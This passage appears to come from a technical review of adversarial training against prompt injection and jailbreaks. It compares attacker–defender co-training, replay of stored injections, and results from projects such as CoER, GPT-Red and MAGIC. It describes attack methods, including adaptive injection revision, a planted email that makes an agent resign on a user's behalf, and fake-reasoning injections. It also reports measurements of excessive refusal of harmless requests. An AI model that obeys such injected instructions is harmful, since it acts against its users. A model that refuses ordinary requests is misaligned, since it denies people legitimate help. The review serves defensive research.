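Take the largest difference in ASR, 2.11 points between no past players and both kinds. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.285 × 0.715 + 0.264 × 0.736) / 1,187] = 0.0183,

or 1.83 points. The gap is 1.15 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about a quarter of the time. The gap in safe completion, 2.36 points, is also 1.15 standard errors. For past attackers alone, the difference in ASR is 0.27 standard errors.

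A test that treats the results as independent is too strict, because both defenders faced the same cases. The result of a paired test would depend on how many cases had different outcomes for the two defenders. If there were no more than about 160 such cases, a net difference of 25 would be significant at the usual 5% level. If the results were independent, there would be about 470, and the same difference would fall well short of significance. The published totals are compatible with either number.

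Zhang and colleagues also ran each of their main defenders three times on the test set, with different random seeds for generating text. The table gives means and standard deviations in per cent, and includes a defender trained on templates without any learned attacker.

| Training | ASR, adaptive attacks | Safe completion, adaptive attacks | ASR, fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates only | 31.03 ± 0.42 | 46.70 ± 0.63 | 4.96 ± 1.24 |
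| Co-training, no past players | 28.14 ± 0.30 | 52.93 ± 1.05 | 4.56 ± 0.34 |
| Co-training, both kinds | 25.78 ± 1.02 | 54.84 ± 0.80 | 4.37 ± 1.24 |

The ASR gap between the two co-trained defenders is 2.36 points, nearly four times its standard error across seeds, so the two-sided defender is probably the safer of these two models on these 1,187 cases. The three repetitions reuse the same cases and the same two sets of weights, so we can't tell from them whether a second training run would give the same result. Moving from templates to co-training raised safe completion by 6.2 points, and adding past players raised it by 1.9. Against the fixed templates, the two co-trained defenders performed almost equally.

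The test attacker may also have favoured the two-sided defender. Zhang and colleagues tested every defender in this comparison against one frozen attacker from the two-sided run. Only the defender from that run had trained against closely related attackers, which alone could explain a two-point advantage. Testing each defender against attackers from all the runs would show how much of the advantage remains.

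The compared checkpoints also come from different training steps, 430 for the two-sided defender and 550 for the one without past players. Zhang and colleagues chose step 430 because the defender's training reward peaked there, but that reward also depends on which opponents the program happened to draw. Over the whole log, the reward fell from 0.30 to 0.19 as the attackers got stronger, so a peak may reflect a run of easier opponents as well as a better defender.

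Each version also came from a single training run. Tava's three runs differed only in their random seeds and the training requests drawn with them, yet the attackers succeeded in 33.5%, 17.3% and 25.2% of attempts over the whole of training. Those rates were measured against a changing defender on a small set of jailbreak requests, and *CoER*'s test results may vary much less. But even if the standard deviation of those results between runs were only 2 points, a developer would need about a dozen runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.4 points. Each run would need 56 GPUs, so the experiment would be expensive.

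## Storing successful injections and reusing old attackers

*CoER* uses eight GPUs to run its past attackers during co-training. Adding them to the defender's opponents, without also keeping past defenders, hardly lowered the attack success rate (ASR). Storing the attackers' injections would take far less compute. The attackers were more useful after co-training, when Zhang and colleagues had them attack stronger models and collected the runs in which those models stayed safe.

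### Texts and checkpoints compared

| | Stored text | Stored attacker checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | About a kilobyte | About 18 gigabytes for a 9-billion-parameter model |
| Cost of each use | Only the defender's episode | A second model must also generate text |
| New task or page | The text stays the same and may no longer fit | The attacker writes a new injection to fit |
| New defender | The text can't respond to it | The attacker can revise after a failed attempt |
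| Checking | One check covers every later use | Every new injection needs a check |
| Risk of memorised wording | High if the same texts recur often | Lower, though the tactic may still repeat |

Injections take far less storage than old attackers. The largest collection of injections in PIPETTE, by He and colleagues, has 8,299 texts. At 800 characters each, the upper end of what *CoER* asks its attacker to write, they would take up less than 7 megabytes.

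*CoER* suggests how much less effective a stored text is because it can't adapt. Its attacker normally sees the agent's behaviour and its own earlier attempts. With up to three injections per task, it succeeded against the untrained model in 38.75% of cases with this information and 29.57% without it. The drop would probably be larger for a stored text on a new task, because the text also can't refer to the page around it.

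Stored texts may also work only against the defender they were found on. In an early training run, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen models, then tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, so a collection made against an older defender may miss the weaknesses of a newer one. But fixed texts make defenders easy to compare, because they all face the same attack. This is how Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red's attacks worked better on earlier GPT-5 models.

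*CoER* illustrates the risk that a defender memorises the wording of attacks. Training on fixed templates cut the success rate of such templates by 62%, from 13.10% to 4.96%, but cut that of adaptive attacks by only 25%, from 41.31% to 31.03%. Memorisation may not explain the whole difference, because adaptive attacks are harder to resist anyway. Still, a low attack success rate on replayed texts is poor evidence of general resistance.

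### Why replay trains the defender but not the attacker

The reinforcement learning in these methods is on-policy, meaning that a model learns from behaviour that its current weights produced. In the defender's case, each update is based on

*A* × log π(*y* | *h*, *d*),

where *h* is everything the agent has read and done so far, *d* is the injection, *y* is the agent's response, π is the probability the defender gives to that response, and *A* is the advantage. The injection is part of the input. The training program can take inputs from anywhere, as long as the current defender writes the response. An old injection is therefore as valid for training as a new one, although the choice of injections does determine which attacks the defender learns to resist.

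For the attacker, *d* is the response, so a text written by an older version comes from different weights than the ones being trained. The program could correct for this by multiplying the update by a ratio, the new attacker's probability of writing the text divided by the old attacker's. But that ratio is a product over every token (a word or piece of a word), so small differences compound. If the new attacker is 2% less likely to write each of 150 tokens, the ratio is about 0.05, and if it is 2% more likely, the ratio is about 20. A few texts would then dominate the training. *CoER* avoids this problem by rejecting episodes from weights more than one version old.

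Old successes can still help an attacker in other ways. It can learn to copy them by supervised learning, as *CoER*'s attacker does with other models' attacks before co-training. The program can also bring back an old goal and let the attacker write a new text for it. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Safety Self-Play, which trains one model both to write jailbreaks and to refuse them. The program stores the attack text when the defence fails, so that the defender can face it again, and only the goal when the attack fails, so that the attacker can write a new text for it.

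Replay also avoids the noise that mixed opponents can cause in ARLAS, because all 16 attempts can use the same stored injection. Any differences in reward then come from the defender.

Under GRPO, replaying an attack that the defender already resists reliably has little effect on the defender. If the defender completes the task safely 99% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain only successes and provide no learning signal. If its success rate slips to 90%, about 81% of groups contain both successes and failures, and training starts to repair the defence. Most of the computing used on old attacks therefore only confirms that the defender still resists them.

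### A replay procedure

A developer could run replay as follows.

1. Rerun each new success before storing it. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 injections, of which 100 work half the time and 900 work 2% of the time. One trial of each would yield about 50 successes from the good attacks and 18 from the poor ones. If the program then runs those 68 four more times and keeps any that succeed again, it will keep about 47 of the good ones and only one or two of the poor ones.
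2. Remove near-duplicates. Comparing wording isn't enough, because an attacker can change the names and the filler while reusing one tactic. A developer could use a catalogue of tactics like PIPETTE's to limit the number of texts per tactic. PIPETTE itself filters only the catalogue, and every successful text goes into the training set.
3. Store the whole case. PIPETTE keeps the user's task, the attacker's goal and the text. The record should also include the insertion point and the starting state of the simulated accounts, since a text that works in the body of an email may fail in a calendar entry. The version of the defender it beat and its success rate are useful as well.
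4. Retest against the current defender. Running 8,299 texts four times each would take 33,196 episodes, as many as 16 iterations of ARLAS. A random sample of 300 is enough to estimate an overall ASR of 5% with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.
5. Choose a tactic first and then one of its texts. Otherwise a tactic with 2,000 stored variants will crowd out one with 20. Attacks that now succeed deserve extra weight, but those that fail should keep a minimum share.
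6. Mix the stored attacks with fresh ones and with clean tasks. Fresh attacks expose new weaknesses, and clean tasks discourage the defender from treating every page as hostile.

The right share of episodes for stored attacks will depend on the size of the collection. If a tenth of the 2,048 episodes in an ARLAS iteration went to replay, going through a collection of 8,299 texts once would take 40 iterations, and ARLAS ran for only 15. Choosing by tactic reduces this problem, because the defender needs to practise each tactic, not each text. With a very small collection, the same few texts keep returning. With one training method, *COPA*'s model forgot earlier attacks despite replaying its 60 stored examples.

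### What happens to attacks that stop working

Safety Self-Play gives each stored item a priority of

(1 − *r*) + *c*√(ln *N* / (*n* + 1)),

where *r* is the latest reward on a scale from 0 to 1, *n* is how many times the item has been replayed, *N* is the number of items in the pool and *c* is a constant. The left-hand term favours items on which the model did badly, and the other favours items it has rarely seen again. With *N* = 100 and *c* = 0.5, an item with a reward of 0.25 after nine replays has a priority of 1.09. A new item with a reward of 0.5 starts at 1.57, so it goes first, and falls below the older item after three replays.

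After each replay, the new reward overwrites the old one, and the program deletes the item if the reward has reached a set threshold. This keeps training focused on unsolved cases, but it makes the pool poor protection against forgetting, because the program can't detect when a deleted attack starts working again. The program can also delete an attack too early, since a single failure can be enough, and an attack that succeeds 30% of the time has a 70% chance of failing on its next replay.

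Moving such attacks to a reserve list and regularly retesting a few of them would avoid this with little extra work. Real attackers have no reason to delete an injection just because a defender once resisted it. An old injection can stay on a web page for years, and attackers can reuse it with no effort.

Wang and colleagues report that after Safety Self-Play, six kinds of jailbreak succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B in 1.3–3.0% of cases, down from 38.6–94.5% with no defence. This compares whole methods, so it doesn't show how much the replay contributed. It also concerns harmful requests, which a model can simply refuse. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025), another method for jailbreaks, trains an attacker and a defender in repeated rounds. One of its defenders is the chat model mentioned earlier that resisted nearly all injections as a tool-using agent but could hardly finish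 a task. Zhang and colleagues had a similar result with another of its defenders, which completed 5.73% of clean tasks.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the best-known example of training an agent on its current failures, using the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. OpenAI trained an attacker by reinforcement learning and let it test draft injections in a simulator that returned the agent's reasoning and actions. In one simulated attack, the attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

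When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. One round of this training produced a checkpoint that OpenAI released to all Atlas users. The developers can also copy tactics seen in real attacks into this loop and use records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

The loop suits a company that has to respond quickly to a new threat. But OpenAI doesn't say whether attacks remain in training after the agent learns to resist them. If they don't, the loop, like the pool in Safety Self-Play, will miss old attacks that start working again unless separate tests catch them.

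### Practising on stored attacks or copying safe answers

A developer can train the defender on a collection of attacks by reinforcement learning or supervised learning. He et al. compared the two methods on the same collections. For supervised learning, they recorded what the untrained model did when a page contained no injection, then trained it to take the same actions with the injection present. For reinforcement learning, the defender made its own attempts and earned a reward of 1 only for finishing the task without carrying out the attack.

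The table gives the results in per cent for collections from three attackers: RL-Hammer, PISmith and PIPETTE's own. Each attack success rate (ASR) is the highest among three attacks not used in training. Before training, Qwen3-4B finished 61.9% of clean tasks and Llama-3.1-8B finished 40.2%.

| Model | Source of attacks | ASR after practice | ASR after copying | Clean tasks finished after practice | Clean tasks finished after copying |
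|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 27.5 | 15.0 | 54.6 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 47.5 | 12.5 | 60.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 20.0 | 2.5 | 59.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.0 | 15.0 | 29.9 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27.5 | 20.0 | 25.8 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 10.0 | 5.0 | 35.1 | 29.9 |

Copying gave the lower ASR in all six comparisons, but the model also finished fewer clean tasks each time. Some of the drop in ASR may therefore reflect a model that is worse at tasks in general, especially for Llama, whose clean-task completion fell by more than half when it copied safe answers to RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks. The ASR figures come from 40 test cases, so each one changes the ASR by 2.5 percentage points.

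Training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the lowest ASR with both models and both training methods. PIPETTE's collections were also the largest, but size can't fully explain this, because training Qwen on PISmith's 7,132 texts gave a much worse result than training it on RL-Hammer's 4,282.

PIPETTE's full method adds a more detailed reward, which relies on knowing exactly which text is the injection. After the defender responds, the program calculates how likely each token of the response would have been under two hidden instructions, one telling the model to ignore the injection and the other telling it to obey. The score for a token *y* is

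log [π(*y* | ignore) / π(*y* | obey)].

A token gets a positive score when it fits the user's task better than it fits the attack, so the defender gets credit for the useful parts of a response even if the episode fails. A preparatory stage taught Qwen to check tool results for instructions. Qwen then finished 59 of 97 clean tasks when trained with rewards for those checks and for the final outcome, and 63 when token scores were added. The four-task difference is small, but the ASR under a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting also fell, from 2.38% to 1.43%.

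The trained defenders held up well against a search that could make 248 attempts per task. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the search succeeded in 28 of 40 cases before training and in two afterwards. But all the stored attacks had succeeded against the untrained model, and He and colleagues ran only one round of attack collection and defence. They acknowledge that this approach can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the hardened model. A second round may be hard to start, because a fresh attacker might succeed too rarely to learn.

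### Training on the weaker half

OpenAI also trained its production model GPT-5.6 on attacks written in advance by GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues ran each attack several times against a defender to measure the attack's strength, then used the weaker half for training and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out all the agentic coding tasks and one dataset from each general area, such as web search. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half the attacks in each of these held-out sets, and as many as 89% in one.

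Splitting the attacks by strength tests whether training on weaker attacks helps a defender resist stronger ones, which is a harder test than a random sample of unseen attacks. But the same attacker wrote both halves, so a tactic in the test half may also appear in the training half in a less effective form. The ranking also depends on the defender the researchers used to measure strength, and different attacks may be strongest against GPT-5.6.

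Chance also affects the ranking. If every attack had a true success rate of 30% and ran ten times, the top-ranked half would have succeeded in 41% of those trials but would succeed in only about 30% of new ones. An 11-point drop would therefore appear even if training had no effect. Comparing models on a fresh run of the same attacks avoids this error.

The split does not measure forgetting, because that would require attacks that an earlier GPT model had learned to resist. It also can't show what replay contributed. For that, OpenAI would have had to train a similar model without the stored attacks, or with new attacks throughout training. The split also doesn't show that a developer should prefer weak attacks for training, since it was meant to create a hard test.

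When GPT-Red could query each model and revise its attacks, its average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%, lower than against any of the earlier models tested. GPT-5.6 also resisted every injection in a set that people had written for a 2025 competition, although a grading error initially counted one as successful. On direct injections that imitate a model's own reasoning, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6, but the two models differ in much more than their exposure to GPT-Red's attacks.

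### Old attackers and stronger teachers

Zhang and colleagues reused old attackers in the last stage of *CoER*, after co-training. The retained attackers injected text while two stronger teacher models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, worked on the training tasks. The attackers could revise their injections in response to what the teachers did. The defender then learned to copy the teachers' successful runs.

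The researchers began with 7,859 runs in which a teacher had encountered an injection, resisted it and finished the task. Automatic checks removed 885 for faults such as tool errors, too many repeated calls or more than 15 turns. The researchers then kept one run per task, favouring those with greater exposure to the attack, which left 4,907. They added 853 successful runs in which the agent had never reached the injection, for a final set of 5,760 examples. The defender trained on each example once.

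During this stage, the success rate of adaptive attacks against the co-trained defender fell from 25.78% to 0.22%, and the share of tasks the defender completed safely rose from 54.84% to 76.24%. This is by far the largest improvement in the project, so it matters whether it came from the teachers, the old attackers or the earlier co-training.

To help separate them, Zhang and colleagues ran a two-by-two test. They trained defenders starting from either the untrained model or the co-trained one, on runs collected under either fixed attacks or the retained attackers. All four training sets used the same source tasks, teacher contributions and number of examples. The first two results in the table come from a single attempt on each of 1,187 cases. In the last column, a case counts as broken if any of eight attempts succeeded, two from each of four retained attackers.

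| Starting model | Attacks on the teachers | ASR | Safe completion | ASR over eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Fixed | 15.00% (178 cases) | 58.97% | 23.00% |
| Untrained | Retained attackers | 5.98% (71) | 66.98% | 11.96% |
| Co-trained | Fixed | 9.01% (107) | 65.04% | 15.00% |
| Co-trained | Retained attackers | 0.25% (3) | 75.40% | 4.97% |

Using the retained attackers prevented 107 successful attacks when training began from the untrained model and 104 when it began from the co-trained one. Both differences exceed seven standard errors, even if the results are treated as independent. Starting from the co-trained model prevented 71 successful attacks without the retained attackers and 68 with them. The two benefits are roughly additive, and the experiment gives little evidence that either makes the other more effective. Each of the four results comes from a single training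 run.

The teacher models matter at least as much. Training the defender to copy their runs under fixed attacks cut its attack success rate (ASR) from about 41% to 15% without any old attackers or co-training, while co-training alone cut it to only about 26%. GLM-5.2, which supplied 81% of the examples, had an ASR of 0.42% on the same test, so most of the examples came from a model that already resisted nearly all these attacks. A developer whose own model is the strongest available would have no such teacher. Zhang and colleagues list the dependence on teachers as a limitation and don't report what the teachers' runs cost.

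The test also doesn't show whether the attackers had to be old. The retained attackers could write new text for each page and revise it, while the fixed attacks stayed the same. Collecting the same number of runs with only the newest attacker would show whether using a range of checkpoints helps. Without that comparison, the result supports using trained, adaptive attackers to collect examples, but is weaker evidence for keeping an archive.

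### Attackers from outside the family

All the attackers in the two-by-two test came from *CoER*'s own training, as did those that had challenged the teachers. The defender may therefore have learned to resist this family of attackers while remaining vulnerable to others. Zhang and colleagues tried to address this by freezing the finished defender and training an attacker further against it. The attacker's success rate never rose above 0.59%. But the attacker started from one of the co-trained checkpoints, and at a success rate of about 0.4% it had very few successes to learn from.

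An external test called AgentLAB used GPT-5.4 to write the attacks and let it revise each failed attack once. Co-training cut the ASR from 37.4% to 15.8%, but the supervised stage then cut it only to 14.1%, a difference of 16 cases out of 949, or about one standard error. The same stage had nearly eliminated successful attacks by *CoER*'s own attackers. AgentLAB's attack goals were also new to the defender, so the change of attacker may not fully explain the smaller effect on AgentLAB. Safe completion did improve, from 70.4% to 77.1%.

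The supervised stage helped much more against unfamiliar attacks with fixed wording than against the one outside attacker that could adapt. On InjecAgent, a public collection that the project hadn't used in training, the ASR fell from 4.34% to zero. With a stronger version of the same attacks, it fell from 17.35% to 1.97%.

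## Co-training without an archive of attackers

Old attackers are useful in training only if the newest one has stopped using tactics that the defender still needs to practise against. An archive would add little if the newest attacker kept every tactic it had learned and could pick the right one for each defender. Several teams train without stored attackers, and their results give some idea of how close an attacker can come to doing this. The largest of these projects is GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026.

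### GPT-Red's self-play

Wallace and colleagues train one attacker against a group of different defenders, which learn at the same time as the attacker. The program picks one defender for each task, and the rest of the round follows the steps described earlier.

The attacker has two tools. A terminal lets it write files and run code. A query tool inserts a draft injection into the task, runs the chosen defender on that task, and returns what the defender did. It can also return a judge's comments and the defender's token probabilities. The attacker can then edit the draft or write a program that produces many variants. In one task, the attacker worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities.

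To test the query tool, the researchers gave a frozen attacker a fixed number of queries. The attacker broke more cases by revising drafts in sequence than by writing the same number of independent drafts, especially when it had many queries. GPT-5.5 without the tool did about as well as the human competitors on scenarios from the 2025 injection competition, and it did much better with the tool. Wallace and colleagues report in OpenAI's announcement that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans.

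The tool lets the attacker find out how a particular defender behaves before choosing a tactic, so one set of weights can hold tactics that would otherwise be spread over several archived checkpoints.

### What happened during training

Wallace and colleagues studied the training itself in smaller runs, where the attacker tried to make a chat model break a developer's rule. The attacker started as an internal model trained to help with any request, and the defender as a smaller GPT-5-series model. These runs produced the dips in ASR mentioned earlier, as the defender learned to stop one tactic after another. Simple attempts to override the system message appeared early, and more complex attacks, such as text imitating the defender's own reasoning, only later.

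That order suggests progress, since a cycling attacker would keep returning to the simple attacks. But the researchers inferred the order from reading the attacks and don't report how often each tactic appeared over time, so an old tactic could have returned for a while without appearing in their account.

The defender's resistance to direct injections in held-out tests rose almost steadily. It rose faster and ended higher than when the defender trained against a frozen attacker, even one with the query tool. This is good evidence that training the attacker helps, but weaker evidence that the defender did not forget, because the measure is an average. If a defender gained 6 points on five test sets and lost 12 on a sixth, its average would still rise by 3.

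The researchers also paired attackers and defenders from different points in the run. Early attackers were weak, and later ones succeeded more often against nearly all the defender checkpoints, old and new. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender and were more likely than co-trained attackers to settle on a few tactics.

The self-play attacker kept its ability to beat old defenders. That doesn't prove it kept its old tactics, because a newer and stronger attack may also work on an old defender. This matters because defenders no longer train against simple overrides once the attacker stops using them.

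### One defender or many

In Wallace and colleagues' preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. They found that training it against many defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack, pushed it to look for the weaknesses of each. They support this with the earlier test on nine frozen models, in which the attacker evidently learned more than one universal trick. But they give no figures for the single-defender runs, so it's hard to tell how much variety the extra defenders added. The frozen-model test also can't show whether cycling occurs, since only the attacker was learning.

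Training a group of defenders together can keep the attacks varied without stopping the defenders from cycling, as the earlier three-tactic example shows. Suppose dA, dB and dC all train at once, and the attacker can tell them apart. It learns to use B against dA, C against dB and A against dC, so it keeps all three tactics. But if each defender trains only on the attacks aimed at it, dA turns into dB, dB into dC and dC into dA. The developer again has one defender of each kind, and one tactic still succeeds against each of them 80% of the time.

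The developer can also pool the attacks on all three defenders and train a new defender on them. The pool is an equal mixture of A, B and C, which favours the broad defender dAll over any specialist. Attacking the current defenders has thus produced the mixture that would otherwise come from an archive of attackers. OpenAI did something similar when it trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red had already written, though Wallace and colleagues don't say which models those attacks targeted.

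GPT-Red's final training run also relied more on past models than the term "self-play" suggests. The attacker started from GPT-5.5 and trained against a suite of OpenAI's past models, up to and including GPT-5.5. These models served as past defenders, like the ones that Zhang and colleagues keep in *CoER*. In their general description, Wallace and colleagues say that the defenders learn alongside the attacker, but they don't make clear whether the past models stayed frozen in this run.

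Several of those models had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. OpenAI began using the predecessors with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, but with GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. Earlier attackers may therefore still have influenced the defenders, even though the co-training used no attacker checkpoints.

The paper has no ablation that adds past attackers to the self-play, so it can't show whether they would have helped. It does show that a developer can train a strong attacker and a much more robust model without an archive of attackers, at least with many defenders, many kinds of task and about as much compute as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. Few other developers could afford that much compute.

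### One model in both roles

Smaller projects have tried simpler designs, mostly against jailbreaks of chat models. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to make the defender misjudge it, and the defender answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. Half of the 26,000 original requests are harmless, and the attacker also wins if the defender refuses one of those, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

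Both roles share the same weights, so every update for one role also changes the other. The program therefore normalises the rewards of the two roles separately. It also trains the model to copy its original version's ordinary answers, which preserves its conversational ability.

Qwen2.5-14B's ASR on the disguised harmful requests in WildGuardTest, a public test set, fell from 16.9% to 8.0%. A version trained only as a defender, on a fixed set of attacks, reached 12.2%. The live attacker helped on this test, but the two versions were almost equal, at 10.6% and 10.4%, on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people had written and shared.

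The experiment also measured the variety of the attacks, which GPT-4o sorted into 35 known tactics. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. The effective number of tactics, which gives less weight to rare ones, was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 in self-play.

A defender that keeps changing can evidently help keep attacks varied, but it doesn't always. Tava's attackers also trained against a changing defender, and their attacks became much more alike. The two studies used different models and measured variety differently, so it's unclear why their results disagree.

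In Self-RedTeam's training curves, the defender starts badly and improves steadily. The published experiments don't test later defenders against earlier attackers, so they can't rule out forgetting. They also count tactics at only one point, which can't show whether the tactics cycle.

### Two models trained in turn

Wen and colleagues object to sharing weights between attacker and defender because the two roles push the weights in opposite directions. *MAGIC* uses separate models and freezes each in turn while the other learns. An ordinary chat model often refuses to write attacks, so the attacker first learns to copy examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request. The training then uses 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless requests.

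*MAGIC* cut the ASR of disguised requests in WildGuardTest against Qwen2.5-7B from 36.5% to 2.3%. Attacks spread over several messages were much harder to stop. In a test that gave the attacker ten strategies per request and counted the attack as successful if any worked, the ASR fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%. The design allows for multi-message conversations, but the attacker's warm-up included no examples of them.

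Wen and colleagues used 320 harmful requests to test attackers against defenders from different stages of training. The attacker improved at first, the defender adapted, and the attacker then had trouble finding better attacks. They interpret this as the game reaching an equilibrium. It could also mean that this attacker was too limited to find better attacks, in which case a stronger one might break the same defender. Wen and colleagues use the comparison to judge the attacker's progress and don't discuss whether the defender lost any defences it had learned earlier.

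In one of *MAGIC*'s ablations, the main benefit of training against a live attacker was that the defender refused fewer harmless requests. It answered 94.5% of them in a test of excessive refusal, compared with 81.2% for a defender trained against a frozen attacker. But its ASR was higher on disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, another public set, at 19.8% compared with 12.7%.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also alternates between training the attacker and the defender. Its method, AdvGRPO, trains the attacker alone at first, then switches between the two models every ten steps. Half of the defender's requests are harmless. The closest comparison is AdvGame, from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025). AdvGame updates both models at the same time and has a judge compare pairs of answers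 instead of scoring each one. The table gives the ASR in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B as the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues took the top three rows from the AdvGame paper.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 |
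| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 |

Results for the same method can vary widely between teams. Self-RedTeam's developers reported a drop from 39.0% to 22.2% on DAN for this model, but the table and *MAGIC*'s evaluation both show almost no improvement.

AdvGRPO's larger attacker produced a safer defender on all four sets, which fits the idea that a better attacker provides better practice. DAN remained a weak point, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the training attacks were too narrow. Their attacker nearly always presented the harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. A bonus for less predictable wording mostly changed the story's surface details, and it cut the attacker's success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. Another method of keeping the wording varied had almost no effect on the tactics. These tests used a frozen GPT-4.1 as the defender, so they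 don't show how much a defender trained alongside the attacker would have broadened the attacks.

The researchers also stop training when the attacker's reward levels off, because they worry that the defender would otherwise overfit to the attacker's few tactics. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves less time for a cycle to appear, and the researchers didn't test later defenders against saved attackers.

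### Broad tasks and small updates

When tasks vary widely, dropping a good habit can make a defender fail more of them. In the earlier two-source example, the defender stopped checking the second source because attackers had begun to plant injections there. Suppose those injections succeed 40% of the time when the defender checks, and that a share *s* of its tasks can't be finished without the second source. Always checking completes 60% of tasks safely, while never checking completes 1 − *s*, so never checking is worse when *s* is above 0.4. A capable defender might instead learn to check only when the task requires it, which would safely complete more tasks than either.

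GPT-Red's training includes email, web browsing, programming and images. Wallace and colleagues don't compare it with training on a narrower range, so the effect of the wider range on cycling remains untested. The harmless requests in the three chat projects also add variety, but their main purpose is to prevent excessive refusal.

Small updates work by keeping either side from moving far before the other can respond. A simple model shows their limits. Let *x* be how much the attacker favours the false notice over an injection in the second source, and *y* how much more exposed the defender is to the false notice. Both are zero at equilibrium, and the attacker's advantage is *xy*. If each side takes a step of size η in the direction that helps it, then

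*x*′ = *x* + η*y* and *y*′ = *y* − η*x*.

Each step multiplies *x*² + *y*² by 1 + η², so the pair spirals outwards. With η = 0.1, a full circle takes about 63 steps and the distance from equilibrium grows by 37%. With η = 0.01, a circle takes about 628 steps and the distance grows by 3%. Smaller updates slow the cycle but don't end it, and a short run might stop before the cycle is noticeable.

Most of these methods also clip their updates. In AdvGRPO, once a token's probability has changed by 20% in the direction the reward favours, that token stops contributing to the gradient for the current batch. The limit applies to each batch separately, so ten successive 20% increases can still multiply a probability by about six.

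Bullwinkel and colleagues come closest to testing small moves on language models. In one ablation, they switched which side was training after every step instead of every ten, so each side had less time to adapt to a frozen opponent. Over three runs of each setup, the average ASR on DAN was 28.2% when switching every step and 22.9% when switching every ten. That gap is about 1.1 standard errors, and the differences on the other sets were smaller. They found no sign that quicker switching helps, but they measured final safety rather than cycling.

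### Staying close to a reference model

Another common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. If *R* is the reward for response *y* to text *h*, training maximises the average of

*R* − β log [π(*y* | *h*) / π_ref(*y* | *h*)],

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference give to the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(*R*/β). It moves towards better responses by degrees, where an unpenalised best response would switch to the best one completely.

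In the three-tactic example, suppose the defender chooses among dA, dB and dC, with minus the ASR as its reward and equal thirds as its reference. Without a penalty for departing from the reference, it answers tactic A with dA alone, which B beats 80% of the time. With a penalty weight of β = 0.5, it uses dA 56% of the time, dB 31% and dC the rest, and no tactic succeeds against that mixture more than 53% of the time. If the attacker has the same penalty and both sides keep responding to each other, they settle at equal thirds and the cycle ends. With β = 0.05, the defender answers tactic A with dA 99.8% of the time, and the cycle continues.

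The strong penalty that stops the cycle also keeps the defender from reaching its best defence. If dAll is also available and the reference gives each of the four defenders a quarter share, β = 0.5 limits dAll's share to 37%. The ASR then settles at 0.33, whereas dAll alone would keep it to 0.15.

Self-RedTeam, *MAGIC*, AdvGRPO, AdvGame and ARLAS all use such a penalty. AdvGRPO sets β to 0.1 for the attacker and 0.05 for the defender, with the main rewards between 0 and 1. The example is far too simple to give the right value for a language model, but it suggests that a penalty this weak might not stop a cycle by itself. The ablations of *MAGIC*, Self-RedTeam and AdvGRPO keep the penalty in every reinforcement-learning version, so they don't show what it contributes.

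Paulus and colleagues argue that with these penalties their game has exactly one equilibrium, because the best response to each text doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it. But the response they write down also depends on the original request, which the defender never sees. As in *MAGIC*, the same text can come from a harmful or a harmless request, so the defender's best response does depend on what the attacker does. Even if the game had only one equilibrium, training might not reach it. In the three-tactic game, alternating training circles around the only equilibrium.

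### Averaging past weights

AdvGame has a further safeguard that brings history back in another form. The models that write its training attacks and answers are moving averages of the attacker's and defender's weights. After each update, the program replaces the average with

(1 − γ) × old average + γ × current weights.

With γ = 0.05, for example, the latest 14 versions make up about half of the average, and earlier ones count for progressively less. This takes little extra storage and no payoff table. However, averaging the weights of a model that favours tactic A and one that favours tactic B may not produce a model that uses each half the time, so the convergence results for fictitious play don't apply.

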